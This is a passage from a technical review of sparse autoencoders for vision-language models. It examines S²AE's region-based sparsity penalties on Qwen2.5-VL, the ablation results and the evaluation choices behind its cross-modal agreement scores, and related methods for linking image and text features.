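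The standard SAE failed when the directions matched, which seems to contradict the synthetic test in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, where an ordinary SAE trained on both modalities did best when the directions matched. But the two tests used different data and different kinds of SAE. Dhimoïla and colleagues used data with strong one-modality features that act as markers, and they note that an SAE that picks features one at a time may learn duplicate features. Their result may therefore be due more to that type of SAE than to reconstruction training in general.

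Merging two directions that are 0.42 apart into one halfway between them would lose 21% of the concept's squared activation in each modality. Yet the aligned SAE explained about as much of the variance as the standard one: 83.7% against 85.9% in the small CLIP model, and 88.5% against 88.4% in SigLIP2. The small difference was partly guaranteed, because Dhimoïla and colleagues chose the strength of the extra term to keep the loss of explained variance below five percentage points. Still, they found many more links through shared features within that limit.

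A concept can have different measured directions in images and text and still have a direction that both share. The giraffe direction for images, (0.8, 0, 0.6), can be 0.8 times an image marker (1, 0, 0) plus 0.6 times a giraffe direction (0, 0, 1). The text direction, (0, 0.8, 0.6), would be 0.8 times a text marker (0, 1, 0) plus 0.6 times the same giraffe direction. Separate SAEs would find two giraffe directions with a similarity of 0.36, although the part that represents giraffes is identical. A dictionary with markers needs one extra active feature per input but can represent 1,000 concepts with 1,002 features instead of 2,000.

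The baseball result may come from information that varies between images, such as visual details that captions never mention. If photographs of baseball usually contain such details, an SAE trained only on images may include them in its baseball direction. A marker that is the same for every image probably can't explain the result, because each separate SAE has an offset that can absorb a constant. To test the first explanation, one could remove the components along one-modality features from both baseball directions and measure the distance again. Images and text would share a baseball direction if the distance fell close to zero, but the concept itself would have two directions if it stayed near 0.42.

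All these measurements come from dual encoders. The theorem by Kaushik and colleagues doesn't carry over directly to a generative model such as Qwen2.5-VL, because it starts from matching pairs of vectors, and there is no rule for pairing image patches with words. Corollary 1 doesn't require pairs, so if a middle layer of Qwen2.5-VL represents "dog" along one direction in patches and another in words, the same pressure to learn two features applies.

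## Grouping image patches so that a feature covers one region

The standard SAE loss adds up the errors of separate patches, so it penalizes a scattered mask no more than a compact one. S²AE, the structured sparse autoencoder that Liao and colleagues trained on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, divides each training image into regions and adds two penalties that depend on how a feature's active patches are spread over them. It uses the regions only during training. Afterwards, it encodes each patch from that patch's vector alone, as a standard SAE does, so any improvement in its masks must come from the features it learned.

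### Dividing an image into regions

Liao and colleagues assume that patches showing the same thing attend to each other. They build the regions of an image in five steps:

1. **Average the attention.** Take the attention weights between all pairs of patches in every layer and average them over the layers. The result is a matrix Ā, in which the entry for i and j is how much patch i attends to patch j.
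2. **Turn attention into distance.** Compute dᴬ = Norm(−(Ā + Āᵀ)). The sum combines both directions, because in the language model a patch attends only to itself and to earlier patches. The minus sign makes strong attention a short distance, and Norm rescales each row to run from 0 to 1.
3. **Measure distance in the image.** Count the steps across and down between two patches and rescale in the same way to get dˢ.
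4. **Combine the two.** The final distance is dᵢⱼ = dᴬᵢⱼ × (dˢᵢⱼ)^0.02.
5. **Cluster.** Start with every patch as its own group and keep merging the closest groups until 20 remain.

An exponent of 0.02 makes the second factor weak. In a grid of 16 by 16 patches, the largest possible distance is 30 steps. For two neighbours in a corner, dˢ is 1/30 and the factor is 0.93, while for opposite corners it is 1. Position therefore changes the distance between two different patches by at most 7%. This can still decide which groups merge when attention distances are nearly equal. If a corner patch has an attention distance of 0.99 to its neighbour and 0.97 to the opposite corner, the combined distances are 0.92 and 0.97, so the neighbour becomes the closer of the two. Near-ties are probably common, because most attention weights between hundreds of patches are tiny.

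Without the spatial factor, regions contained stray patches far from the rest. Liao and colleagues chose the exponent using the silhouette score, which for one patch is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is the patch's average distance to its own region and b is its average distance to the nearest other region. They computed the score on 50 samples, once with attention distances and once with spatial distances. A larger exponent raised the spatial score but lowered the attention score, and they judged that values from 0.01 to 0.02 balanced the two. Both scores measure how compact the regions are, not whether they match objects.

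Averaging attention over all layers gave tidier regions than using a single layer. It also means the SAEs for layers 5, 10, 15 and 20 all train with the same regions, so the layer 5 SAE learns from groupings that partly reflect attention in much later layers.

The clustering divides every image into 20 regions, so each region averages about 13 of the 256 patches. Because this number is fixed, the clustering may split a close-up of one dog into several regions, and it may have to group several objects into one region in a photograph of a crowded market.

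### The two penalties

Both penalties count the patches where a feature is active and ignore how strongly it is active there. If feature j is active on nᵣⱼ patches of region r, its score for that region is

sᵣⱼ = √nᵣⱼ

Adding up these scores over all regions gives a number that can be called the feature's spread, Sⱼ = Σᵣ sᵣⱼ. With N features and G regions, the penalties are

- Exclusive sparsity: L_ES = (1/N) Σⱼ Sⱼ²
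- Group sparsity: L_GS = (1/G) Σⱼ Sⱼ

and the training loss is

L = L_SAE + 0.1 L_ES + 0.01 L_GS

where L_SAE is the loss of the standard SAE. Liao and colleagues write the penalties as sums over regions and features, but the result is the same. They describe exclusive sparsity as making regions compete for a feature and group sparsity as making the patches within a region agree. In fact both penalties depend only on the spreads, which one squares and the other doesn't.

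An example with two regions of four patches shows why squaring matters. The table leaves out the averaging factors 1/N and 1/G.

| Active features | Spread of each | Exclusive sparsity | Group sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, on all four patches of one region | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| One, on two patches of each region | 2.83 | 8 | 2.83 |
| Four, on one patch each of one region | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| One, on all eight patches | 4 | 16 | 4 |
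| Two, each on all four patches of its own region | 2 | 8 | 4 |

The first two rows have the same number of activations, but exclusive sparsity is twice as high when the feature is active in both regions. It is no higher in the third row than in the first, so it does not distinguish one feature covering a region from four features covering a patch each. Group sparsity does, and is lower for the single feature (2 rather than 4). Between regions, only exclusive sparsity differs. It falls from 16 when the two regions share a feature to 8 when each has its own, while group sparsity is 4 in both cases.

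Neither penalty alone favors a feature that covers all four patches. A feature active on only three has an exclusive sparsity of 3 and a group sparsity of 1.73, both lower than for full coverage. Group sparsity favors full coverage only when reconstructing the fourth patch requires an active feature. Extending the existing feature to that patch then adds 0.27 to group sparsity, while activating a new one adds 1, and exclusive sparsity rises by 1 either way.

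### Counting activations without measuring their strength

To count activations, S²AE replaces each positive activation with 1. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, so training uses a straight-through estimator, which computes gradients as if the replacement had left the activation unchanged.

If a feature is active on n patches of a region, group sparsity lowers its activation on each patch with a gradient proportional to 1/√n. The gradient is 1 for an isolated patch and 0.5 for each of four patches in the same region, so isolated activations tend to disappear first. Exclusive sparsity multiplies this gradient by twice the feature's spread, which makes it strongest for features active in many regions.

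The penalties exert no force on patches where a feature is inactive, so they can't directly fill a hole in its mask. They can weaken other features on that patch, and reducing the reconstruction error may then activate the feature that already covers the rest of the region. S²AE is therefore better suited to removing activation that spills outside a region than to completing a partial mask.

Liao and colleagues introduced the replacement to avoid shrinkage, the tendency of sparsity penalties to make useful activations too small. It solves only part of the problem. The penalty's value no longer depends on an activation's strength, but each training step still pushes all active values down by the same amount, strong or weak, just as the older penalty on the sum of activations does.

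### Results on Qwen2.5-VL-7B

Liao and colleagues compared S²AE with a standard TopK SAE on 5,000 images. For each active feature, they took its highest IoU (overlap divided by combined area) with any of the image's 20 regions, then averaged over features. S²AE scored higher at all four layers, with the largest gains in the shallow and middle ones. They report an average gain of 6.06%, but don't say whether this is in percentage points or a relative increase.

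Reconstruction hardly changed, with both SAEs explaining more than 99% of the variance in the activations. S²AE used fewer active features, between 180 and 215 per input depending on the layer, compared with 256 for the standard SAE. Both have a TopK limit of 256, but S²AE's penalties presumably push some of the selected values to zero.

Some of the gain in average IoU may come from having fewer active features rather than from better masks. Suppose four features have IoUs of 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1 in an image, for an average of 0.55. If training switches off the fourth, the average rises to 0.7 although no mask has improved. Removing a feature that fires on random patches may well be useful, but it doesn't make a banana mask more complete. A standard SAE limited to about 195 active features, S²AE's average, would show how much of the gain comes from sparsity alone, but Liao and colleagues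 don't report results for one.

The average IoU also has no baseline. A feature active on the whole image would score 0.05 if all 20 regions were the same size, but 0.78 if the largest region covered 200 of the 256 patches. Clustering can produce one huge region and many tiny ones. Scoring each mask against the regions of a different image would show what IoU to expect by chance.

The score is also limited because it starts from each feature and looks for a matching region, so a dictionary with many good features for sky and none for hats could score well. Starting from each region and looking for the best feature would show that hats have no feature.

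### What each penalty contributes

Liao and colleagues also trained versions with only one of the penalties. They scored these by average IoU with the regions and by within-group agreement. For two patches of the same region, agreement is the number of features active on both divided by the number active on at least one. This is averaged over pairs of patches and over regions.

| Exclusive sparsity | Group sparsity | Average IoU with regions | Within-group agreement |
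|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.524 | 0.199 |
| Yes | No | 0.568 | 0.080 |
| No | Yes | 0.522 | 0.211 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.555 | 0.153 |

All of the improvement in IoU comes from exclusive sparsity. Group sparsity alone changed both scores very little. Adding it to exclusive sparsity lowered the IoU from 0.568 to 0.555 but recovered some of the agreement that exclusive sparsity had removed.

Liao and colleagues describe the combination of both penalties as balanced, and it is more balanced than exclusive sparsity alone. But they designed group sparsity to make patches in a region activate the same features, and with both penalties, agreement was still lower than in the standard SAE. At the standard SAE's agreement of 0.199, two patches with 256 active features each share about 85 of them, or a third. If S²AE has 200 active features per patch, its 0.153 corresponds to about 53 shared features,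 or just over a quarter.

Some of this fall may be harmless. Suppose two patches of a dog each have two active features, one that fires on every patch of the image and one that fires only on that patch. The two patches share one of three features, so their agreement is 1/3. If exclusive sparsity removes the feature that fires everywhere, agreement drops to zero, even though that feature did not distinguish the dog from the rest of the image. Subtracting the agreement between patches in different regions would correct for this. Mencattini and colleagues made a similar correction when they scored Spatial-SAE, and their penalty increased the corrected agreement.

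The ablation is also hard to reconcile with the printed formulas and weights. With 114,688 features and 20 regions, exclusive sparsity gives a squared spread a weight of 0.1 / 114,688, or about 0.0000009, while group sparsity gives a spread a weight of 0.01 / 20, or 0.0005. Both penalties would push activations down, but since a spread can't exceed 72 in an image of 256 patches, exclusive sparsity would push at most a quarter as hard. Yet in the experiments exclusive sparsity had a large effect and group sparsity almost none. The code may scale the penalties differently, for example by adding up spreads over a whole batch. Anyone who reimplements S²AE from the formulas could get quite different results.

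Each row of the ablation gives one value, with no range over repeated training runs, so the difference between 0.524 and 0.522 could easily be noise. The fall in agreement from 0.199 to 0.080 is much less likely to be noise.

### Scoring with the regions used in training

S²AE's penalties favour features that stay within one attention-based region, and the IoU score measures how well features match regions built in the same way. Liao and colleagues call these regions ground-truth labels, but no person has checked them. A higher score therefore shows that the penalties worked, but not that the features fit objects better.

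A feature's reported IoU with the clustered regions can rise while its fit with the actual object gets worse. Suppose a bench covers 12 patches and the clustering puts it in one region with the 4 patches of its shadow. A feature that covers exactly the bench scores 12/16, or 0.75, while one that covers the bench and its shadow scores 1. If the clustering often makes this mistake, training could move the feature from the first mask towards the second.

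The gain isn't trivial, though, because S²AE encodes each patch separately, without access to the regions. To match the regions better, it must have learned directions in the patch vectors that follow the attention groupings, so the result is some evidence that such directions exist. The evidence is weaker because the SAE may have been trained on some of the test images. They come from the same collection as the training images, and Liao and colleagues don't describe a held-out set.

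Labels made by people would provide an independent test of the masks, as the labelled photographs of the ADE20K dataset did for Spatial-SAE. Mencattini and colleagues also had the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 rate masks without being told which SAE had produced them. Its ratings of mask quality and of how consistent a feature's meaning was across images rose for all four SAE types. These results support spatial penalties in general, but Spatial-SAE uses a different penalty and a model without text, so S²AE still needs its own test.

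The same test on S²AE wouldn't require new training. A researcher could run ADE20K photographs through Qwen2.5-VL, choose the feature with the best F1 for each labelled class on half of the images, and score it on the other half. Doing this for both the standard SAE and S²AE would show which one has better features for classes such as "bench" or "grass". Comparing the 20 regions with the labelled areas would also help, because if the regions fit the objects poorly, a feature that matched the regions perfectly would too.

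### Two dogs in two regions

Exclusive sparsity can penalise a feature that correctly activates on several objects of the same kind. For example, an image might contain two dogs, each covering four patches, that the clustering puts in separate regions. A dog feature should be active on all eight patches. Calculated as in the example above, its exclusive sparsity is 16, compared with 8 for two features that cover one dog each. The disadvantage grows with the number of objects, and with five such dogs the values are 100 for one shared feature and 20 for five separate ones.

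A large object has the same problem if the clustering splits it into several regions. Suppose a dog in a close-up fills five regions of 12 patches each. One feature for the whole dog has an exclusive sparsity of 300, while five features for its parts total 60. The penalty would therefore encourage separate features for a cat's body and for individual people, even if the model itself treated the people as instances of one concept. Liao and colleagues count these separate features as progress.

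However, S²AE encodes each patch separately, so two dogs with identical vectors always activate the same features. The penalty can assign different features to the left and right dogs only if training uses some difference in their vectors, such as breed, pose or position. If there is no usable difference, the penalty can only weaken the dog feature on both dogs, which increases the reconstruction error that training also minimizes. The damage from exclusive sparsity therefore depends on what else the patch vectors contain, which is a lot of information in the middle layers of a large model.

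The problem also depends on how the patches are clustered. Liao and colleagues treat the glasses in the picture with two tables as one target region, in which case exclusive sparsity gave no incentive to separate them. The weak spatial factor helps because it lets distant patches join the same region if they attend to each other strongly enough.

Average IoU can't detect this failure, because it also gives higher scores to features that cover a single region. A direct test would use photographs in which each dog is labelled separately. It would take features that cover a lone dog well, count how often they cover both dogs in photographs of two, and compare the results for S²AE and the standard SAE. Anyone can look for this failure on Liao and colleagues' public website, which shows example images and masks for each feature. But they ranked these images partly by IoU, so photographs with two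 dogs in different regions are less likely to appear.

The penalty in Spatial-SAE avoids the problem because it depends on differences between neighbouring patches. If dogs occupy the first two and last two patches in a row of six, one feature active on both dogs has the pattern 1 1 0 0 1 1, with two changes between neighbours. Two separate features, with the patterns 1 1 0 0 0 0 and 0 0 0 0 1 1, have one change each, so the total is the same. The penalty can therefore discourage scattered masks without discouraging a feature from covering every dog.

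### The same penalties in a later study

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, adapted S²AE's regions and penalties for MOSAIC, a method that traces a model's answer back to training examples that influenced it. They trained SAEs with 8,192 features, 128 of them active per input, on two smaller generative models, Qwen3-VL-2B and Gemma-4-E2B. They first trained the SAEs for reconstruction alone, then added the penalties in a second stage.

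They also changed the formulas to use the square root of the share of a region's patches that are active, rather than the square root of the number of active patches. A feature that fully covers a region then scores 1 whether the region has 4 patches or 100. They also divide exclusive sparsity by the number of regions, to make it less sensitive to how finely the clustering splits the image.

The first change weakens the penalty for spill onto large backgrounds. Suppose a feature covers all 4 patches of a bench region and spills onto 4 of the 100 patches in a lawn region. In S²AE, this spill doubles the feature's spread from 2 to 4 and quadruples the exclusive sparsity penalty from 4 to 16. With shares, the spread rises from 1 to 1 + √0.04, or 1.2, so the penalty, which is the spread squared, rises from 1 to 1.44.

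Yao and colleagues measured the result without using the regions, so their scores avoid some of the circularity in the IoU test:

- **Footprint** is the share of an image's patches on which a feature is active.
- **Relative fragmentation** (they call it contiguity) is the number of separate pieces in a mask divided by the number expected for a random mask of the same size. A lower value means a more connected mask.
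- **Similarity lift** is the monosemanticity score of a feature's active patches in DINOv2, minus the score of random patches from the same images.
- **Grounding** starts with the word most associated with a feature. The researchers switch the feature off on its active patches and measure how much harder the word becomes for the model to predict, as a share of the effect of removing all image information. They then subtract the result for a control feature with a similar number of active patches.

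The table gives their results for Qwen3-VL-2B on VizWiz, a set of captioned photographs taken by blind people. The last row shows the results with an added objective that aligns text phrases with image regions.

| SAE | Footprint | Relative fragmentation | Similarity lift | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.312 | 0.641 | 0.0139 | 0.048 |
| With region penalties | 0.120 | 0.574 | 0.0049 | 0.012 |
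| With region penalties and phrase alignment | 0.083 | 0.548 | 0.0214 | 0.084 |

The region penalties made masks much smaller and somewhat more connected, but the patches inside them had less in common (similarity lift fell by about two thirds) and mattered less for the associated word (grounding fell by three quarters). This is the best available evidence against treating a compact mask as a sign of a better concept, since it comes from an independent group that wanted the penalties to work.

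Some of the fall in similarity lift may come from averaging over a different set of features. Yao and colleagues compute the lift only for features with a median footprint below 25%, because a random mask can't serve as a comparison when a feature covers nearly the whole image. Smaller masks therefore bring in features that were previously too broad to count. On another dataset, GQA, 20% of the standard SAE's features met the limit, compared with 100% for the full method.

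That limit doesn't apply to grounding. The full method had even smaller masks and the highest grounding score in the table, although switching a feature off on fewer patches might be expected to have a smaller effect. Small masks can evidently affect the model, but the region penalties alone didn't produce small masks with that effect in this experiment. The result may not hold for the original S²AE, because the model, dictionary and formulas all differ.

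A few patches with very large vectors can account for most of the variance, so a reconstruction can explain 99% of it and still lose small signals that the model needs. Yao and colleagues also tested reconstruction more directly, by passing the SAE's output to the rest of the model and measuring the model's performance. On VizWiz, the fine-tuned Qwen model's caption score fell only from 0.757 to 0.747. On GQA, a set of questions about images, the fine-tuned Gemma model answered 59.1% correctly without an SAE, 58.7% with one at layer 19, and 33.2% with one at layer 12. Liao and colleagues report only explained variance for their four layers, so it is unknown whether Qwen2.5-VL would answer questions equally well from S²AE's reconstructions at each layer.

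## Whether grouping patches makes image and text meanings agree

S²AE's penalties apply only to image patches, but Liao and colleagues report that its features also became more coherent in text and that their image and text meanings agreed more often. They attribute this to the dictionary that patches and words share. If a feature stops firing on unrelated background patches, its meaning becomes cleaner, so the words that activate it should also have more in common. They call the effect emergent because the loss does not reward agreement between images and text.

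### How a penalty on patches could affect words

Suppose the model represents dogs as (1, 0, 0) and grass as (0, 1, 0), in both patches and words. A dog feature that also fires on grass might have the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0). The word "dog" then scores 0.8 and the word "grass" scores 0.6, so the feature mixes two meanings in text as well. If the penalties stop it from firing on grass patches, its direction can move to (1, 0, 0). The word "grass" then scores 0, so the feature's text meaning improves even though the penalties don't apply to words.

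Grouping patches makes image and text meanings agree only if patches and words share directions. If the model represents the word "dog" as (0, 0, 1), the feature doesn't respond to it before or after grouping.

In some generative models, patches and words seem to share fewer directions in the early layers. *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) tests this by measuring how well a language model's SAE reconstructs image tokens at each layer. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in some language models, image tokens fit the text features only in deeper layers, and calls this pattern "delayed alignment". *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) continued training a language model's SAEs on image-question pairs. Training on image tokens turned the early-layer features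 further from their original directions than training on text tokens alone. The mechanism Liao and colleagues propose may therefore be weaker at layer 5 than at layer 20, depending on the model.

### The reported scores

Liao and colleagues compared the two SAEs using their pipeline of language models, which summarises what activates each feature in images and in text. In the table, "both summaries" is the share of features with both an image and a text summary, among those with at least one. Among features with both, the consistency rate is the share whose summaries agree, and the monosemanticity scores are averages. Each cell gives the standard SAE first and S²AE second.

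| Layer | Both summaries | Consistency rate | Image monosemanticity | Text monosemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.772 → 0.721 | 0.294 → 0.337 | 0.510 → 0.546 | 0.872 → 0.896 |
| 10 | 0.770 → 0.482 | 0.327 → 0.366 | 0.501 → 0.534 | 0.868 → 0.903 |
| 15 | 0.681 → 0.404 | 0.322 → 0.348 | 0.492 → 0.518 | 0.869 → 0.881 |
| 20 | 0.656 → 0.549 | 0.308 → 0.319 | 0.490 → 0.501 | 0.862 → 0.875 |

The consistency rate and both monosemanticity scores rose at every layer. The gain in consistency shrank with depth, from 4.3 percentage points at layer 5 to 1.1 at layer 20. Mask quality also improved most in the shallow and middle layers, which fits the idea that cleaner masks led to more agreement. But the share of features with both summaries fell at every layer, by about 40% at layers 10 and 15.

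Multiplying this share by the consistency rate gives the percentage of all summarised features whose two summaries agree. The remaining features with two summaries have summaries that disagree.

| Layer | Agree, standard SAE | Agree, S²AE | Disagree, standard SAE | Disagree, S²AE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.7% | 24.3% | 54.5% | 47.8% |
| 10 | 25.2% | 17.6% | 51.8% | 30.6% |
| 15 | 21.9% | 14.1% | 46.2% | 26.3% |
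| 20 | 20.2% | 17.5% | 45.4% | 37.4% |

Agreeing features became more common only at layer 5. At layer 10, their share fell by 30%, but the consistency rate still rose because the share of disagreeing features fell by 41%.

The number of agreeing features could still have risen if S²AE had many more live features. At layer 10, S²AE would need 1.43 times as many summarised features as the standard SAE to have the same number that agree. Liao and colleagues don't report these totals, which can differ a lot from the dictionary size. In *SAE-V*, Lou, Li and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the generative models LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Chameleon-7B, with 65,536 and 131,072 features respectively, but found only around 30,000 features were ever active.

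### Features without a text summary

The group with both summaries shrank because fewer features had a text summary. At layer 10, the share with a text summary fell from 81.5% to 49.8%, while the share with an image summary rose from 95.5% to 98.4%. A feature without a text summary may not fire for any words, or may fire for words that have nothing in common. Exclusive sparsity may contribute to the decline because it favours separate features for separate image regions, which could leave fewer of the dictionary's features for text.

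The consistency rate can rise when features lose their text summaries, even if no feature gains a matching meaning. Suppose ten features have both an image summary and a text summary, and the two agree for three of those features, a rate of 30%. If four of the other seven features lose their text summaries, six features still have both, and the same three agreements make the rate 50%.

Selection can also raise the monosemanticity scores, because the reported gains cover only features with both summaries. Liao and colleagues report image scores separately for features with only an image summary. Weighting the two groups by their shares gives an average for all features with an image summary. With S²AE, this average rose from 0.507 to 0.538 at layer 5, but fell from 0.498 to 0.489 at layer 10, from 0.488 to 0.473 at layer 15, and from 0.484 to 0.481 at layer 20. S²AE's features were therefore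 slightly less coherent in images, on average, at three of the four layers.

The same calculation for text still shows a gain at every layer, for example from 0.868 to 0.903 at layer 10. But it leaves out features without a text summary, including any that fire for unrelated words. If S²AE has more of these features, its average can rise simply because more of the least coherent features are left out.

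The evidence for a real improvement is stronger at layer 5. A larger share of features had image and text meanings that agreed, and image monosemanticity improved even with the image-only features included. The table doesn't show whether the penalties caused these changes through the shared dictionary, as Liao and colleagues propose, or in some other way.

### The pug and umpire feature

The S²AE feature summarized as "pug dog" for images and "umpire" for text counts as a disagreement under the definitions in Liao and colleagues' table. Further training could change its effect on the consistency rate in different ways.

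If the feature began to fire for the word "pug" instead of "umpire", its two meanings would agree, which would be a real improvement. The consistency rate would also rise if the feature stopped firing for words, because it would leave the group. The feature would then detect pugs in images more cleanly, but the modality split would remain, since text about pugs would still activate a different feature or none at all.

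The "umpire" summary could also be misleading, because the pipeline collects the ten captions that activate a feature most, however weakly. Suppose the feature's activation reaches 8 on pugs in images but never exceeds 0.2 on words. If its top ten captions all mention an umpire, the pipeline still gives it a clear text meaning. Reporting the activation strengths next to the summaries would distinguish this case from a feature that responds strongly to both images and text.

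### How the samples and the judge affect agreement

The one-sentence captions may make such mismatches more common, for example by calling a pug just "a small dog". The images come from a collection that Zhang, Shen and colleagues assembled for *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models* (2024), a study that used 46,684 images. If Liao and colleagues used the same number, S²AE's dictionary has about 2.5 features for every caption. A feature for a rare concept may then have fewer than ten suitable captions, so unsuitable ones would make up the rest of the ten.

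It is also unclear whether Qwen2.5-VL processed each caption by itself or after its image. If the image came first, the caption's words could attend to the patches, and a feature might fire on a word because of the image rather than the word's meaning. This could make image and text summaries agree more often in both SAEs.

The choice of images gives S²AE an advantage. Liao and colleagues rank images partly by IoU, which S²AE's training improves. Its reference images may therefore have tidier masks, which are easier to describe. Ranking the images by activation alone for both SAEs would remove this advantage.

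The consistency rate can miss a loss of agreement because any score above zero counts as agreement. If S²AE replaced a feature for dogs in both modalities with one for pugs in images and Pomeranians in text, the agreement score would fall from 1.0 to 0.5, but the rate would stay the same. This could affect the comparison, since Liao and colleagues show examples in which S²AE learns narrower features, but they report only the rate, not the average score. Even by this lenient measure, about two thirds of the S²AE features with both summaries show no agreement between them.

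*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in automated interpretability scores to choices in the pipeline. It also describes earlier work in which showing only the inputs that activate a feature made explanations more specific but less sensitive, meaning they covered fewer of the feature's activations. Liao and colleagues show their judge only ten such inputs per modality, so the summaries don't show what a feature does at weaker activations.

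### Separating selection from improvement

To tell selection from improvement, one would need to follow the same features through training. A researcher could train a standard SAE, make two copies, and continue training both for the same number of steps, adding the penalties to only one. Comparing each feature's summaries before and after would give the following outcomes:

| Before | After | Interpretation |
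|---|---|---|
| Summaries disagree | Summaries agree | Improvement |
| Summaries disagree | Image summary only | Selection |
| Summaries agree | Image summary only | Lost link between images and text |

The copy without the penalties would show how often these changes happen anyway. Yao and colleagues already used this order of training for their adaptation of S²AE.

Matching features between two separately trained SAEs would be less reliable. Paulo and Belrose found that most features had no close match in a second SAE trained on the same data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites a study by Lan and colleagues, which found that SAE features span similar spaces even across different language models. Two SAEs can therefore be similar overall even when many of their individual features don't match.

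Another test would start from a fixed list of concepts, such as the 80 object classes labelled in COCO. For each class, a researcher would find the feature that best detects it in images and the feature that best detects it in captions, then count the classes where the two are the same. Every class would stay in the count, so the score couldn't rise just because features that lost their text meaning were excluded.

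Random baselines would show how much agreement the pipeline finds without meaningful learned features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) fixed either the directions or the activation patterns of SAE features to random values. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. If random features also came close to a consistency rate of 0.3, S²AE's gains of one to four percentage points would be hard to interpret. Repeated training runs would also help in interpreting those gains, since Liao and colleagues give no range for their results.

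### Evidence from other generative models

Zhang and colleagues studied how features affect a model's text instead of comparing two summaries. They trained a TopK SAE with 131,072 features on layer 25 of LLaVA-NeXT-8B. A larger vision-language model then named each feature from the five images that activated it most. GPT-4o accepted 89% of the names in 600 tests, while human experts accepted 75% in 120 judgments. This 14-point difference is much larger than S²AE's gains in consistency. Liao and colleagues used the same judge for both SAEs, so some of its errors may cancel, but the difference between GPT-4o and the experts shows how much the choice of judge can matter.

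One LLaVA feature was active on images of eating and on the printed word "hungry" in an image. When the researchers set it to a high value and asked for a story about Alice and Bob, the model wrote about greed. The feature's effect on the model's text was related to what activated it, but both the eating and the printed word appeared in images.

In other cases the relation was much weaker. A feature active on chairs led to a story about a chairman, and a feature for keys or keychains led to one about analytic software. The chair feature resembles the pug and umpire feature, except that its two meanings share a word. Layer 25 is fairly close to the model's output, so the feature's direction may help the model write the word "chair" as well as represent the object.

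Zhang and colleagues selected 100 object features and steered each one while the model described a white image. The answer changed for only 11 of them. This result may depend on the prompt, but a name that fits a feature's images evidently doesn't guarantee a matching effect on text.

*How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* tests agreement in the opposite direction, starting from descriptions that come from text. It first removes features that fire on more than 5% of images or 0.5% of the original text data, because very common features are hard to interpret. GPT-4o then checks whether any of an image's three strongest features has a description that matches something in the image. The same approach could test S²AE without an image summary, and the description "umpire" would fail on photographs of pugs even if their masks were tidy.

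In *Line of Sight* (2025), human experts looked at the images and text that activated randomly chosen features and labelled a feature "multimodal" if the two descriptions matched. The share of multimodal features rose in deeper layers, as did the share of multimodal neurons in the model itself. In Liao and colleagues' standard SAE, the share of agreeing features fell slightly, from 22.7% at layer 5 to 20.2% at layer 20. The models and judges differ, so the cause of this discrepancy is uncertain, but more agreement in deeper layers would fit the "delayed alignment" pattern.

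Lou and colleagues measure agreement without naming any concepts. For each feature, they take the five text tokens and the five image tokens that activate it most and pair them by rank. The feature's cross-modal weight is

ω = (1/5) Σ cos(tᵢ, vᵢ)

where tᵢ and vᵢ are the model's activation vectors for the i-th text token and the i-th image token.

A high weight doesn't require the same meaning in both modalities, because two vectors that activate the same feature usually share a component. Suppose the vectors for a pug patch and the word "umpire" each have a component of 3 along the feature's direction and a component of 4 along a separate direction, with all three directions perpendicular to each other. Their cosine similarity is 9/25, or 0.36, even though they share only the feature's direction.

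The researchers used these weights to choose which image patches to keep. With only a quarter of the patches, LLaVA-NeXT-7B still classified close to 70% of ImageNet images correctly. Accuracy was lower when patches were chosen by an unweighted count of the features that fired for both images and text. But it was also close to 70% when the count included all active features, whether or not they fired for text. The test therefore shows that active features can identify important patches, but not that the weights measure shared meaning.

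Lou and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaVA-NeXT-7B on different selections of data and found a correlation of 0.84 between a model's average cross-modal weight and its performance on questions about images. That average excludes features with a weight of zero, including those that fire for only one modality. If poorly matched features stopped firing for text, the average would rise even if the remaining features did not improve. Liao and colleagues' consistency rate can rise in the same way.

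## Training and matching methods that link image features to text features

S²AE's loss never compares an image with its caption. Other methods do, either by adding a term to the SAE's training loss or by matching features after training. Most of these methods work on the output vectors of dual encoders. Some define a shared feature as a single direction for both modalities, while others allow it to have one direction for images and another for text.

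### A joint penalty for an image and its caption

Kaushik and colleagues add a group-sparse loss, which combines the code z of an image with the code w of its caption:

L_gs = Σ √(zᵢ² + wᵢ²)

The sum runs over all features. If an image and its caption each activate one feature at strength 1, the loss is 2 when the features differ and √2 (about 1.41) when they are the same. S²AE's penalties also use square roots, but they group the patches of a region instead of an image and its caption.

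The training loss is the reconstruction error for both vectors plus λ times L_gs. Because L_gs also falls when activations shrink, a large λ can push some of the selected activations to zero. Kaushik and colleagues tried four values of λ and chose 0.05, the largest that still left an average of 32 active features per input. Images and captions share one encoder and one dictionary, but each modality has its own learned offset. The offsets can account for the constant part of the modality gap, so no feature has to represent it.

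They also apply a random mask before the TopK step during training. It switches off each feature with a probability of 0.2, and switches off the same features for an image and its caption. Suppose the SAE has one dog feature for photographs and another for captions. In 32% of training pairs, the mask leaves exactly one of the two available. If the photograph and the caption then both use that feature, it learns from both. The mask also lets rarely used features into the top 32, which reduces the number of dead features.

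The table shows how often the codes gave the right label in zero-shot classification.

| Vectors used | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE codes | 41.8% | 30.3% |
| With group-sparse loss | 52.6% | 35.4% |
| With group-sparse loss and mask | 55.4% | 37.3% |
| Original CLIP vectors | 68.7% | 68.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from the training loss. On ImageNet, the standard SAE loses 38 points, and the full method recovers only 7 of them.

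The gain was larger when more features could be active. In a second set of runs with weaker settings and 4,096 features, the loss and mask together added 2.6 points on ImageNet with 16 active features and 11 points with 64. This fits the earlier argument that sharing requires extra active features when image and text directions differ.

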